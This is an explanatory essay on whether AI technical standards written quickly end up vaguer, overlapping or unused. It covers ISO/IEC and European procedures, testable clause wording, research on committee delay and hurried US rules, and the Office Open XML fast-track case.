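# Speed and enforceable quality in AI standards

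## What AI standards are and how to judge them

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements or gives guidance for repeated use. A recognised body agrees on it or a government issues it. Older standards specify things like screw threads, plug pins and the strength of crash helmets. AI standards deal with less tangible things, such as how a company should manage a system's risks, what it should record about its training data, and how well the system has to work when the input is poor. Governments and standards bodies are issuing more and more AI standards, often against tight deadlines, which raises the question of whether standards written quickly are vague, overlapping or unused more often than standards written slowly.

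### Who writes standards and what gives them force

The two main international bodies are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). Their members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain, which cast the votes. A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, SC 42, writes international AI standards. The ITU, a United Nations agency, and the IEEE, an association of engineers, run their own programmes. Europe has three official bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write AI standards. In China, a national committee, TC260, writes most of the AI security standards. Mandatory Chinese standards have the prefix GB, and recommended ones have GB/T. Companies also write documents together in industry groups, and some of these documents later enter the official system.

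Most standards are voluntary until a government or customer requires them. A law may cite a standard, a licensing authority may refuse permission to a service that does not meet it, or a public buyer may write it into a contract. Customers may also insist on a certificate from an outside auditor, as some do for ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard on how an organisation manages its AI. The penalty for ignoring the same standard can therefore range from a lost sale to a ban.

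### From proposal to publication

Standards bodies differ in their procedures, though the AI Standards Hub finds six broad stages common to ISO, BSI, the ITU and the IEEE. The ISO/IEC rulebook, *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), describes these stages most exactly. Its current edition took effect on 5 October 2026. The last column below shows the fast-track procedure in that edition, which ISO and IEC call the adoption process.

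| Stage | What happens | Fixed period | In the adoption process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries active in the committee vote on starting the project | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair so decides | A 4-week vote |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | None | Removed |
| Committee | National bodies comment and the experts revise | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Removed |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Kept |
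| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | Removed |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks | Kept |

A new project needs a two-thirds majority of the active countries that vote, and at least four or five of them must name experts to do the work. The enquiry and approval votes need the same majority, and they fail if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Between votes, the committee works by consensus, which the rulebook defines as the "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership judges whether there is consensus, and opponents have a right to be heard but no veto.

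With one committee draft, the comment and voting periods add up to 38 weeks, just under nine months. But ISO and IEC allow a project 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of 12 months, before they cancel it. Most of the time in a long project therefore goes into writing drafts and answering comments, since committees have to respond to every comment they receive. Skipping drafts saves much more time than shortening a ballot by a few weeks.

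According to an ISO circular to its committees (ISO, 2026), the adoption process replaces both the old fast-track procedure and a similar route that the joint ISO and IEC technical committee used for outside specifications. Another organisation submits a document it has already published. After a four-week vote, the document goes straight to enquiry, and if it passes and needs no immediate changes, it is published. The fixed periods total at most 22 weeks. If comments show that the text does need immediate changes, the adoption ends, or the document moves to the ordinary process if the proposer chose that option. National bodies can therefore accept or reject the text, but they cannot change it during adoption. This route shortens the international review but not necessarily the writing, which may already have taken several years.

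Other shortcuts are milder. The chair of an ISO or IEC committee can now drop the committee stage without a committee decision, although the rulebook advises against this where it could harm consensus or quality. An ordinary project can also skip the approval vote if it passes its enquiry and no technical changes follow.

European standards follow a similar path. Under the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), national bodies comment and vote on the draft during a 12-week public enquiry, which is followed by an eight-week formal vote on the final text. National members must then adopt the standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* shortens the formal vote to four weeks, starting in the last quarter of 2026. From the first quarter of 2027, standards will normally be published directly after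 a positive enquiry, with a formal vote only if the committee makes technical changes. This looks sensible for drafts that nobody wants to change, but it also gives a committee in a hurry a reason to leave a useful correction for the next edition. It is too early to know how often that will happen.

The quickest European documents do not need a vote by national bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and/or CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2024) defines a Workshop Agreement as a document that records an agreement among the named people and organisations that wrote it, so its authority is narrower than that of a document approved by national bodies.

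### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

EU product laws commonly state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the official standards bodies write for this purpose at the European Commission's request. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), the request names the legal provisions that need support and sets target dates. An annex to the standard maps its requirements to those provisions, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping.

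A published standard has no legal effect until the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *OJEU citation EC checklist*, it must first verify that the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. Once the standard is cited, a product that meets it has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In its answers to common questions about AI standards, the Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because authorities must now show that the product does not comply.

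The standard is voluntary. Companies may prove compliance with another technical solution, as the European Commission's *Harmonised standards* confirms, but they must then build and defend that proof themselves. For most firms the cited standard will be easier, so if its wording is lax, the law becomes lax in practice for everyone who relies on the standard.

The presumption has limits. It applies only to what the standard covers, and KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, guidance from a German body for workplace safety and standards, warns that even a cited standard may not cover every necessary aspect. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard falls short, and the Commission must then decide on the objection. International standards also don't carry the presumption automatically. The Commission found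 that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard.

These checks take time. CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* gives averages for 2024: 1.7 years for the Commission to prepare and adopt a request, 3.1 years to draft a harmonised standard from scratch (4.4 if it builds on ISO or IEC work), and 1.2 years from submission to citation. The whole process averaged 6.1 years. European standards with no link to a law took only 2.6 or 2.7 years to draft, and CEN and CENELEC attribute the difference mainly to the extra checks. That is plausible, but the comparison does not match standards by subject, and a standard that supports a safety law may also be harder to write. CEN and CENELEC published the figures to rebut a claim that European standards take eight years. The AI Act's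 standards, which have run behind their deadlines, are in the slower group.

### Two kinds of speed

"Rapid proliferation" of standards can mean that one document goes from start to publication quickly, or that one system publishes many documents a year. People often confuse the two.

A standards body with 90 three-year projects under way publishes 30 standards a year in a steady state, and none of them is rushed. A small committee with two six-month projects under way publishes only four a year, but drafts each one quickly. Short drafting times and high output are likely to cause different problems. A short drafting time leaves less room to settle exact wording and try out a test. High output makes it harder to notice when two groups are regulating the same thing, and harder for companies to keep up. A system can have both problems at once.

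### Four measures

Comparing a European radio standard with a Chinese rule for chatbots requires measures that do not depend on any single body's procedure, and four are enough.

Drafting time is the number of months from the formal start of a standard to its publication. Official figures leave out some of the work. ISO and IEC allow a preliminary stage of up to 24 months before a project formally begins, and they do not count the time laboratories spend trying out a test method. The figures also omit work done on a document before it entered the adoption process. A fair comparison has to mention any earlier work that is known.

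A requirement is testable if two competent assessors, given the same evidence, would agree on whether a company has met it. European standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. But assessors may still disagree about a "shall" requirement if it relies on words like "appropriate" or "sufficient".

Two or more standards overlap when they set requirements on the same thing for the same party. A general testing standard and a medical standard that sets the specific numbers for it do not overlap, because they do different parts of the job. Overlap includes conflict, but standards that agree can also overlap, and a company may then have to prove the same thing twice. CEN and CENELEC forbid European standards to contradict one another, but this rule does not prevent such duplication, and it does not bind other governments or industry groups.

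A standard counts as used if there is evidence that organisations apply it or that an authority enforces it: certificates, licence decisions, contract terms or fines. Publication does not count, and neither does citation in the Official Journal, which only gives organisations a reason to use the standard. Age complicates this measure because most AI standards are new, and one published six months ago has had little chance to gain users, however well written it is.

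### Turning a vague clause into a testable one

Suppose a standard contains this requirement:

> The provider shall ensure appropriate robustness.

Robustness means that a system keeps working when its input is degraded or unusual. Suppose further that the system looks at chest X-rays and flags likely pneumonia, so that a doctor reads those images first. One assessor might accept a report that the system coped well with blurred images. Another might demand results from hospitals the system had never seen. Nothing in the clause settles who is right. A testable version could read:

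> An independent laboratory shall run the system on 1,000 X-rays of patients with confirmed pneumonia, chosen at random from ten hospitals that supplied no training data. The laboratory shall add the image noise specified in Annex A. The system passes if it flags at least 919 of the 1,000 images.

The metric is sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the system flags. The threshold is 90%, and the sample is the thousand images. The pass rule asks for 919 and not 900 because a sample can flatter a system by luck. For a required sensitivity p and a sample of n images, a common statistical rule sets the pass mark at

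p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 1,000 this comes to 0.9186, or 919 images after rounding up. With only 100 images the threshold would be 96. If the clause required just 90 hits out of 100, a system with a true sensitivity of 88% would pass about one time in three. Under the stricter rule with 1,000 images, it would pass less than once in a thousand attempts, but a system with a true sensitivity of 91% would fail about five times in six, even though it exceeds the required 90%.

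Somebody on the committee will object to that, and somebody else to the ten hospitals or the noise. Members can argue about every number in the new clause, whereas nobody objects to "appropriate". This is the most straightforward reason to expect hurried standards to be vague, though we need evidence to know whether they are.

Many AI systems need still more detail. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so a standard should not require identical results. They propose that it fix the software versions and random seeds for a first measurement, then require measuring how much the results vary under controlled changes. For a chatbot, the clause would also have to state how many runs are needed and what to do when their results differ.

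### Testable but wrong

A system that flags every X-ray passes the new clause, scoring 1,000 out of 1,000 with or without noise. Such a system is useless because it leaves the doctor's queue unchanged, yet two assessors would agree that it passes. Under the old, vague clause, an inspector could at least have argued that the system was not appropriate.

That flaw is easy to fix by adding 1,000 images of healthy patients and limiting the false alarms. The choice of noise is harder to fix. Random speckle is easy to specify and reproduce, but the failures that matter in a hospital may come from a new scanner or a different mix of patients. A provider who has read Annex A can also train the system on exactly that speckle. More generally, Bisconti and Galisai write that AI benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching, and that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance.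 They recommend families of tests instead of a single score, but admit that it is difficult to make these precise enough for independent laboratories to get similar results.

The threshold is a separate difficulty because no single number suits every sector. A miss rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want general AI standards to define the test methods and sector standards to set the pass marks. That seems right, but it makes a general standard harder to judge. Such a standard might require the provider to declare a metric, a threshold and a sample in advance, then publish the result. The requirement would count as testable, since assessors could easily agree on whether the provider had met it, but until a sector standard set the number, the provider could still declare a threshold of 60%.

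## What studies of slow committees and rushed rules found

Precise clauses slow committees down because they give members something to argue about. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, the economists Farrell and Simcoe (2009) model this delay as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until the other gives up, though engineers often describe it as a joint search for the best solution. Farrell and Simcoe use their model to show when the delay is worthwhile.

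### Why the better proposal can win by waiting

Two firms each sponsor a proposal for the same standard. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. The firms cannot pay each other off, partly because of antitrust law, and they cannot combine the proposals into a compromise. Both would rather have either proposal than no standard. The contest ends when one of them concedes.

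If the winning proposal has quality q, its sponsor gets Wq and the loser gets Lq. W is larger than L because the winner may own patents on the technology or have a product ready to ship. Farrell and Simcoe measure this vested interest as

v = (W − L)/L

A firm that concedes gets a share of its rival's proposal, and the value of that share does not depend on the quality of its own proposal. A firm that wins gets a larger share of its own proposal, so the better that proposal is, the more the firm gains by winning and the longer it will hold out. The firm with the weaker proposal therefore gives up first, and the better proposal wins. Delay is useful because any firm can claim to have the best technology, but a firm with a poor proposal will not find it worthwhile to wait for years.

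In equilibrium, a firm with a proposal of quality q concedes at time

t(q) = (v/r) × ln(μ/K(q))

Here r is the discount rate, μ is the average quality of proposals, and K(q) is the part of that average that comes from proposals at least as good as q. The waiting time is proportional to the vested interest, v. With almost no vested interest, the better proposal wins almost at once. Delay is most wasteful when both proposals are good, because both firms hold out for a long time and the result is only slightly better than a coin toss would have given.

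More frequent meetings do little to shorten this kind of wait, because the delay comes from bargaining between firms as well as from a shortage of drafting time. The IEC wrote in its annual report for 1994, cited by Farrell and Simcoe, that approval and publication had become 60% faster, while the earlier stages, where experts draft and negotiate, took about as long as before.

### What a deadline gains and loses

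Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral party who cannot judge the proposals but can end the contest by choosing one at random. This could represent a government deadline or a casting vote by a member with no stake in the outcome.

The table applies their formulas to an invented case. Quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the discount rate is 15% a year. "Value" is the expected quality of the standard, discounted for the delay.

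| | Winner's share is twice the loser's (v = 1) | Winner's share is three times the loser's (v = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Value with no deadline | 53 | 46 |
| Value of an immediate coin toss | 50 | 50 |
| Value with the best deadline | 57 | 55 |
| Best deadline | 9.4 months | 6.5 months |
| Average wait with no deadline | 18 months | 36 months |
| Average wait with the best deadline | 6 months | 5 months |
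| Chance that the better proposal wins under that deadline | 78% | 68% |

When the winner gets three times as much as the loser and there is no deadline, the better proposal always wins, and the average quality of the standard is 67. But a firm with a proposal of quality 50 would hold out for almost four years, and one with a proposal of quality 80 for more than 13. After discounting for the delay, the standard is worth 46, less than the 50 that an immediate coin toss would give.

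A deadline of 6.5 months does better than either. Firms with the worst proposals, those below 20, still concede before the deadline, and a coin toss decides between the rest. The better proposal now loses about one contest in three, but the standard is worth more because it arrives much sooner.

Some waiting is useful in both columns, so these results don't support the shortest possible deadline. If excellent proposals are common enough, the neutral party should never step in. Farrell and Simcoe also warn that an official rule of choosing at random could encourage firms to submit weak proposals.

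The model fits compatibility standards better than safety requirements. Two modem makers both need a common protocol, so delay hurts them both. A company facing a new safety requirement may prefer to have no standard. If so, it wants delay, and its patience doesn't indicate that its proposal is good. Even among firms that want a standard, the more patient one may just be larger. Farrell and Simcoe cite earlier work suggesting that small firms are often more eager to have a standard than large ones.

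The assumption that nobody can compromise matters even more. Farrell and Simcoe discuss real committees that escaped deadlock by leaving the choice open. The X.25 standard for data networks included incompatible options to satisfy firms that had already installed equipment, and the V.42 committee settled a dispute over its modem standard by including both protocols. Such standards are quicker to agree on but leave some of the work to others.

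In an AI standard, a word like "appropriate" leaves the choice open in the same way, and a committee facing a deadline would probably agree on such a word before it would pick an option at random. But a committee could also arrive at the same vague clause after five years of conflict.

### What slowed the Internet's standards

Evidence that vested interests slow committees comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that run the Internet. *Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe, 2006) reports that 21 people attended its first meeting in 1986, and that by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000. Most early members were academics and government researchers. As the Internet became a business, companies sent more people and standards took longer. Proposals from 1993 that became standards took an average of 490 days, compared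 with 1,002 days for those from 2001.

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), Simcoe examined whether the first change caused the second. He collected 2,601 drafts submitted to 249 working groups between 1993 and 2003. For each group, he calculated the percentage of organisations on its mailing list that had commercial internet addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Companies may be drawn to harder technical problems that would take longer anyway, so comparing groups with many and few corporate participants would not show whether companies cause the delay. Simcoe therefore used the IETF's informational and experimental documents as a control. The same groups publish these through the same process, but nobody has to comply with them, so companies have much less reason to fight over them. A hard subject or a slow chair should delay both these documents and the standards, while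 a fight over whose technology becomes the standard should delay only the standards.

Simcoe found that each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the control documents. The private-sector share grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight extra months, a large effect given that the average standard took 774 days. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when he compared only documents from the same working group. It rose to 12.3, with a wide margin of error, when he corrected for the possibility that the control documents included contested standards. The effect was strongest for applications and data transport, where new technology was arriving fastest.

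Standards with academic or non-profit authors also took about five months longer, again relative to the control documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to trade because they could not offer a company a patent licence or support for another standard. The evidence for this delay is weaker, and the result was no longer statistically significant when he compared documents from the same group.

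Simcoe's evidence on whether delay improved standards is thin. In earlier versions of his paper, standards that took longer received more later citations, while the control documents showed no such pattern. This could mean that arguing improves a standard, but as he points out, an important standard would attract more arguments and more citations whether or not the arguments improved it. Citations are also closer to a measure of use than of testability.

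The study undermines the common assumption that a standard which took three years got three years of careful work. Some of that time may have gone into a fight over who would profit, and such a fight does not obviously make the wording clearer.

### Rules written in a hurry

US regulation provides better evidence on haste itself. Federal agencies must publish an economic analysis with each major rule they propose, and researchers can score these analyses. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, reviews the rule and the analysis before publication.

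*Does Haste Make Waste in Regulatory Analysis?* (McLaughlin and Ellig, 2010) covers 45 major rules from 2008, the last full year of George W. Bush's presidency. Each rule's analysis had a score from 0 to 5 on 12 criteria, such as whether it showed that the problem existed and whether it considered alternatives. The average total was 27 out of 60. Outgoing administrations tend to rush out "midnight" rules before they leave office. To limit this, the White House had given agencies a deadline of 1 June to propose any rule they wanted to finish before the president's term ended. McLaughlin and Ellig classed the 23 rules that left the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) after that date as midnight rules.

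After correcting for the type of rule, McLaughlin and Ellig found that midnight rules scored about five points lower than earlier ones, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. The raw averages were closer, at 26.6 points for the 23 midnight rules and 27.8 for the 22 earlier ones, because the earlier group included more rules that merely set out how the government would spend or collect money, for example by updating the fees that Medicare pays to hospitals. Agencies analyse such rules poorly at any time of year, and the 15 in the sample averaged 17 points, against 32 for the other 30. The published estimates imply that ten of the 15 were in the earlier group and five were midnight rules.

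Rules with a deadline set by law had averaged 22 points against 29 for the others, but the correction removed that gap, because most of the spending rules had such deadlines. After the correction, the length of OIRA's review also made no measurable difference. Midnight rules in this sample did not get shorter reviews. *Does OIRA Review Improve the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis?* (McLaughlin and Ellig, 2011) cites an earlier study of rules from 1994 to 2009, in which McLaughlin had found that reviews were 25 days shorter in midnight periods.

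The cause of the lower scores in 2008 was therefore probably inside the agencies. They may have run out of time, or the outgoing administration may have stopped caring about the analysis. It is impossible to tell which from the data, because they do not include how long the agencies spent writing each rule.

Ellig and Fike (2016), in *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, extended the data to 2010 and left out the spending rules. The remaining 71 rules averaged 24 on a 40-point scale. Rules that left OIRA after the June date and became final in the midnight period scored about seven points lower, other things being equal. Rules that left OIRA before that date and also became final in the midnight period showed no such drop. Both groups came from the same outgoing administration, so haste is a more likely cause.

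Ellig and Fike also looked at what agencies did before proposing a rule. Giving the public early notice was associated with a score about four points higher, as was consulting state governments. Public meetings were associated with a score four or five points lower, possibly because they give organised interests more influence, so more procedure does not always help. Longer OIRA reviews were associated with better analysis, up to about 200 days. But Ellig and Fike acknowledge that a thorough analysis may take longer to review, and they found no good way to rule this out.

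In their examples, early comments led the Department of Energy to revise its preliminary analysis of efficiency standards for refrigerators. Manufacturers pointed out that efficient models have more parts that need repair, so the department added the repair costs it had left out. It also replaced estimates of electricity use from household surveys with readings from individual appliances.

US law gives employees unpaid leave for a "serious health condition", which is a vague term. In 2006 the Department of Labor asked for comments on how its rules were working and received more than 15,000. Employers complained that a bad cold could meet the definition, which covered more than three days of incapacity with continuing treatment. Labour groups replied that the definition was a clear test that worked. Both had a point, since a clear test can still cover the wrong cases. The department then proposed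 a revised definition. A rushed process might have missed the problem.

Agencies sometimes skip this step and issue an "interim final rule", which can take effect before the public comments. In 2010 they issued eight major interim rules to put parts of the Affordable Care Act into force quickly. Conover and Ellig, in *Beware the Rush to Presumption, Part C*, describe the agencies' analyses of these rules as seriously incomplete, often leaving out significant costs, benefits or alternatives. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, came to the same conclusion about seven interim rules from the Department of Homeland Security. But these rules also differed from ordinary ones in setting up new programmes under strong political pressure, so some of the analyses might have been poor even without the rush.

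Court deadlines are another source of haste. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* compared 47 environmental rules with court deadlines to 25 with statutory deadlines, which are usually more flexible. OIRA reviewed the rules with court deadlines for an average of 30 days and the others for 53. The rules with court deadlines were also shorter and took less time from proposal to final text, but these differences could be due to chance. Page counts and review times are weak measures of quality, and a shorter rule may be clearer.

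Two further studies come closer to measuring results. Porat reports that Carpenter and Grimmer found deadlines made the US Food and Drug Administration more likely to approve drugs it should have rejected. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, Shapiro and Morrall examined 109 major rules and found much smaller net benefits for midnight rules than for others.

Together, these studies are moderate evidence that haste worsens the work behind a rule, but much weaker evidence that it worsens the rule itself. McLaughlin and Ellig think poor analysis and poor rules probably go together, but they did not test this. A rule such as "no vehicle may exceed 50 km/h" is testable even if it was badly analysed, and good analysis does not prevent a rule from being vague. A small group of researchers, mostly at the Mercatus Center, also produced much of the evidence, including the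 scores. Their criteria follow the government's own guidance, which is reassuring, but scores from an independent team would be more so.

### Cases where speed may do no harm

Folmer, Kulcsar and Roes (2013), in *Instant Standard Concept for Data Standards Development*, propose an "instant standard" for data exchange, developed under the pressure of a deliberately shortened process. They estimate that this cuts development time by more than half and keeps quality good enough for systems to work together in practice.

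This estimate comes from the method's own developers, so it calls for some caution. Data standards are also a favourable case, because somebody notices quickly when two hospitals' computers cannot exchange a patient record, and the committee can then correct the text. A flawed requirement on how to manage an AI system's risks could stay in force for years before anyone could show that it had failed.

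*Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, by a long-time participant in computing standards, describes slow committees that deadlock and others that keep adding features until they miss their market. It draws on the writer's experience rather than data, and it also warns against haste. When Sun announced a rival consortium, Motorola's 88open group launched before its partners had agreed on its purpose, and they disagreed in public at the press launch. The paper also recommends publishing tests along with a standard, because a lack of tests can badly damage the standard's acceptance. A fast committee that writes the tests may well produce a more usable standard than a slow one that doesn't.

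### Why fast and slow standards are hard to compare

Comparing the vagueness of fast and slow standards can mislead, because the reasons a standard was fast or slow can also affect its quality directly. The spending rules of 2008, for example, almost completely hid a five-point difference.

Urgency is one such reason, because governments set short deadlines for problems they consider pressing, and those problems may be harder than average. Urgency can also make a rushed standard look better than it is. If a law requires companies to comply by a certain date, they will use whatever standard exists, so a rushed standard may be widely used for reasons unrelated to its text.

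Immature science distorts comparisons of fast and slow standards in both directions. If nobody knows how to measure whether a chatbot is robust, a committee cannot write a good test for it in six months, and may not be able to in six years. When governments set tight deadlines for new technology, the resulting standards will often be vague, and people will blame haste for a problem caused by the immature science. But committees also tend to spend longer on subjects they do not understand, which makes slow standards look vague and can hide real damage from haste elsewhere. Extra time helps most when research is moving quickly enough to produce a test before the committee finishes.

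Political conflict slows committees down, as it did at the IETF, and can also push them towards vague compromises. Fast standards may therefore be clear mainly because nobody objected to them, and a comparison that ignores this would make speed look harmless. A comparison of midnight rules could instead make speed look more harmful than it is, because the politics that makes an administration hurry may also make it careless about evidence.

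Who writes the standard also matters. One company or ministry can write a consistent text much faster than 30 national delegations can, and the result may be easy to test. But it may also favor its author, which was a central complaint about Office Open XML, the Microsoft document format that went through the ISO and IEC fast track. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a firm that knows its proposal will become the standard has the strongest incentive to improve it, but no rival proposal gets a chance to win. A fast standard from a single author is therefore likely to have different faults from one written by a divided committee.

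None of these studies covers AI standards, and none measures how testable a standard's wording is. The closest evidence concerns economic analyses by US agencies and technical protocols for the Internet, neither of which closely resembles a European or Chinese standard on AI risk. A better test would compare similar standards from the same committees before and after a change in procedure. CEN and CENELEC will soon make this comparison possible, because their shorter approval process applies from set dates across many subjects, whether or not a particular standard is urgent or disputed.

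## Office Open XML on the ISO fast track

Office Open XML is the file format behind Microsoft's .docx, .xlsx and .pptx documents. In 2008 it became an international standard, ISO/IEC 29500, through the fast-track procedure, which ISO and IEC have since replaced with the adoption process. Although the format is unrelated to AI, the dispute over it left an unusually full record of what happens when national bodies have to check a very long text quickly.

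### The first ballot

Microsoft gave about 2,000 pages of documentation to Ecma International, an industry association, which set up a committee in December 2005 to turn them into a standard. Two Microsoft employees chaired the committee, and its members included Apple, Intel and the British Library. Within a year the text had grown to about 6,000 pages. Ecma published it in December 2006 and submitted it to ISO and IEC on the 20th.

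The heads of ISO and IEC later set out the dates in a memo, which Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces. National bodies had 30 days to report contradictions with existing standards, then five months, ending on 2 September 2007, to study the text and vote. Reading all of it in that time would have meant covering about 40 pages a day, including weekends.

The draft failed. Only 53% of the countries active in the committee voted yes, short of the required two-thirds, and 26% of all votes were negative, just over the limit of a quarter. The national bodies also sent in 3,522 comments.

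Under the rules, Ecma could propose a response to each comment, a "ballot resolution meeting" would settle the changes, and national bodies could then change their votes. If they still rejected the draft, the fast track would end, though ISO noted in a statement reproduced by Cover Pages that Ecma could resubmit the text through the ordinary process.

### A thousand issues in five days

Many comments raised the same points, so Ecma answered them in 1,027 grouped responses, which it delivered six weeks before the meeting. *Standards Body Weighs Microsoft's Competing Format For Document Sharing* (Mara, 2008) reported that representatives of 37 countries met behind closed doors in Geneva from 25 to 29 February. South Africa's standards body later calculated that 40 hours of meetings allowed less than two and a half minutes per response.

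On the Wednesday, delegates spent half a day deciding what to do with the responses they would not reach. Delegations voted 29 to 0, with two abstentions, to settle them by simple majority in a paper ballot. In that ballot, they approved 825 responses and did not approve the other 13.

The two sides disagree about how many responses the meeting discussed. Microsoft's *Narrative of the ISO/IEC DIS-29500 BRM Meeting* (2008) puts the number at 189, and South Africa put it at 67. Most of the gap comes from one resolution that accepted 126 responses in a block as editorial changes. Microsoft itself describes these as accepted without individual discussion, so South Africa's figure is closer to the truth.

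South Africa also reported that the meeting changed virtually every response it discussed. The other 825 probably needed fewer corrections, since delegations had put their priorities first. But if even one in ten of them needed a correction, more than 80 faulty amendments went through.

National bodies then had until 29 March to reconsider, with a list of the agreed changes but no revised text. According to ISO (2008), support among the active countries rose to 75%, and negative votes fell to 14% of the total, so the draft passed.

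Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. The heads of ISO and IEC agreed that nobody had released a revised text but called this irrelevant, because the rules did not require one for the vote. They answered the complaint that there had been too much to analyse in too little time by saying that national bodies had judged this for themselves when they voted. Linux Pro Magazine's *Microsoft Succeeds* (2008) reported that no appeal won the two-thirds support it needed from the technical boards to go further. The standard came out in November 2008, and IEC (2008) lists it at 7,193 pages.

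The process had problems besides speed. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee offered business partners "marketing contributions" if they joined the national committee and voted yes. Microsoft said that the employee had broken company policy. Sweden annulled its vote because one company had voted more than once. A slower procedure would have left more time for lobbying as well as for reading the proposed standard.

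### Clauses that only Microsoft could implement

The Ecma text included settings to make old documents look the same in new software. One, autoSpaceLikeWord95, dealt with the spacing of East Asian characters. The original clause, preserved in docx4java's *autoSpaceLikeWord95 (Emulate Word 95 Full-Width Character Spacing)*, required applications to "emulate the behavior" of Word 95 but added that nobody could faithfully describe this behaviour in the standard. A programmer outside Microsoft would have had to find a copy of Word 95 and experiment. In *Technical Comments on DIS 29500*, Oracle listed ten such settings, including useWord97LineBreakRules and footnoteLayoutLikeWW8, and objected that programmers could not implement them without knowledge from outside the text.

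After the failed ballot, Ecma wrote the missing rules. Microsoft's *AutoSpaceLikeWord95 Class* quotes the ISO version of the clause, now titled "Incorrectly Adjust Text Spacing for Specific Unicode Ranges". The clause requires software to treat full-width digits and Latin letters as ideographs, which adds unnecessary space, and half-width Japanese katakana as non-ideographs, which removes space that belongs there. It gives the exact character codes and a worked example, so two assessors could easily agree on whether a program follows it.

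Ecma's committee did not describe the behaviour in a year of drafting, but did so in a few lines within months of national bodies rejecting the text. This is the best evidence in the case that review improves testability, because the same clause can be compared before and after. It also suggests that the power to reject the text mattered at least as much as the extra time.

Ecma also rewrote the grammar for spreadsheet formulas in a standard notation. According to Microsoft's *Over halfway there… including some positive changes to the Open XML standard* (2007), this made it easier to test whether software conformed.

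Other clauses were precise but wrong. The Ecma format stored spreadsheet dates as day numbers and preserved a bug from the program Lotus 1-2-3 that treats 1900 as a leap year. Day 60 is therefore 29 February 1900, a date that never existed. Thirty-three national bodies asked for the international date format instead, and the meeting added it by 19 votes to 3, with nine abstentions. Venezuela complained that the old format remained the default.

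The published text still had many faults. Techrights' *DIS 29500 Technical Comments not Adequately Resolved* (2008), an unsigned list of objections, objected that Ecma had left the correct use of "shall", the word that marks a requirement, to an editorial pass that national bodies would not review. By April 2010, according to Microsoft's *Office's Support for ISO/IEC 29500 Strict*, the maintenance group had received over 340 defect reports and closed 242. Some concerned contradictions between what software "shall" do in one passage and what it "may" do in another.

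Alex Brown, who had chaired the Geneva meeting and defended its voting procedure, called the text "lousy with defects" in *Microsoft Fails the Standards Test* (2010) and estimated that 95% of the work of making it useful remained. That figure is obviously rhetorical, but Brown was not an opponent of the standard.

### A second standard for the same documents

ISO and IEC already had a standard for office documents, the OpenDocument format. OASIS, an industry consortium, had developed it between December 2002 and May 2005, and it became ISO/IEC 26300 in 2006. Both OpenDocument and Office Open XML are written for makers of office software and set requirements for text documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Google (2007), which supported OpenDocument, objected that Office Open XML was incompatible with it.

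The 30-day review was meant to catch this kind of problem. Twenty national bodies replied, but the committee's secretariat and the central offices decided that only a vote could settle the issues they raised, and went ahead without calling a meeting. South Africa said that just before the Geneva meeting, officials told delegations that the chair would rule any discussion of contradictions out of order. By its account, the overlap was put off at each stage and no meeting ever dealt with it. The heads of ISO and IEC answered that the rules let the secretariat decide whether to call a meeting, and that national bodies had received all the alleged contradictions along with Ecma's replies.

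A slower process might have merged the two formats, as South Africa wanted in the long run. But Microsoft had already released Office 2007 with its own format and had little reason to abandon it. In a war of attrition, one sponsor eventually gives up, but here both formats became international standards. The overlap arose mainly for commercial reasons, and the fast track removed an opportunity to resolve it.

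Office Open XML's faults are better known than OpenDocument's partly because its opponents went looking for them. OpenDocument was approved unanimously, but Brown remarked that few national bodies, if any, had even glanced at the text before voting for it. Its first version explained spreadsheet formulas mostly through simple examples. A full definition came years later in version 1.2, and Thatcher, who managed Office standards at Microsoft, called it that version's most significant improvement.

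### When Office saved the approved version

The Geneva meeting divided the standard into two variants. "Strict" leaves out the old features that many national bodies disliked, and "Transitional" keeps them for converting existing documents. Brown believed the standard passed because of this division. Countries could vote for Strict and expect to remove Transitional later.

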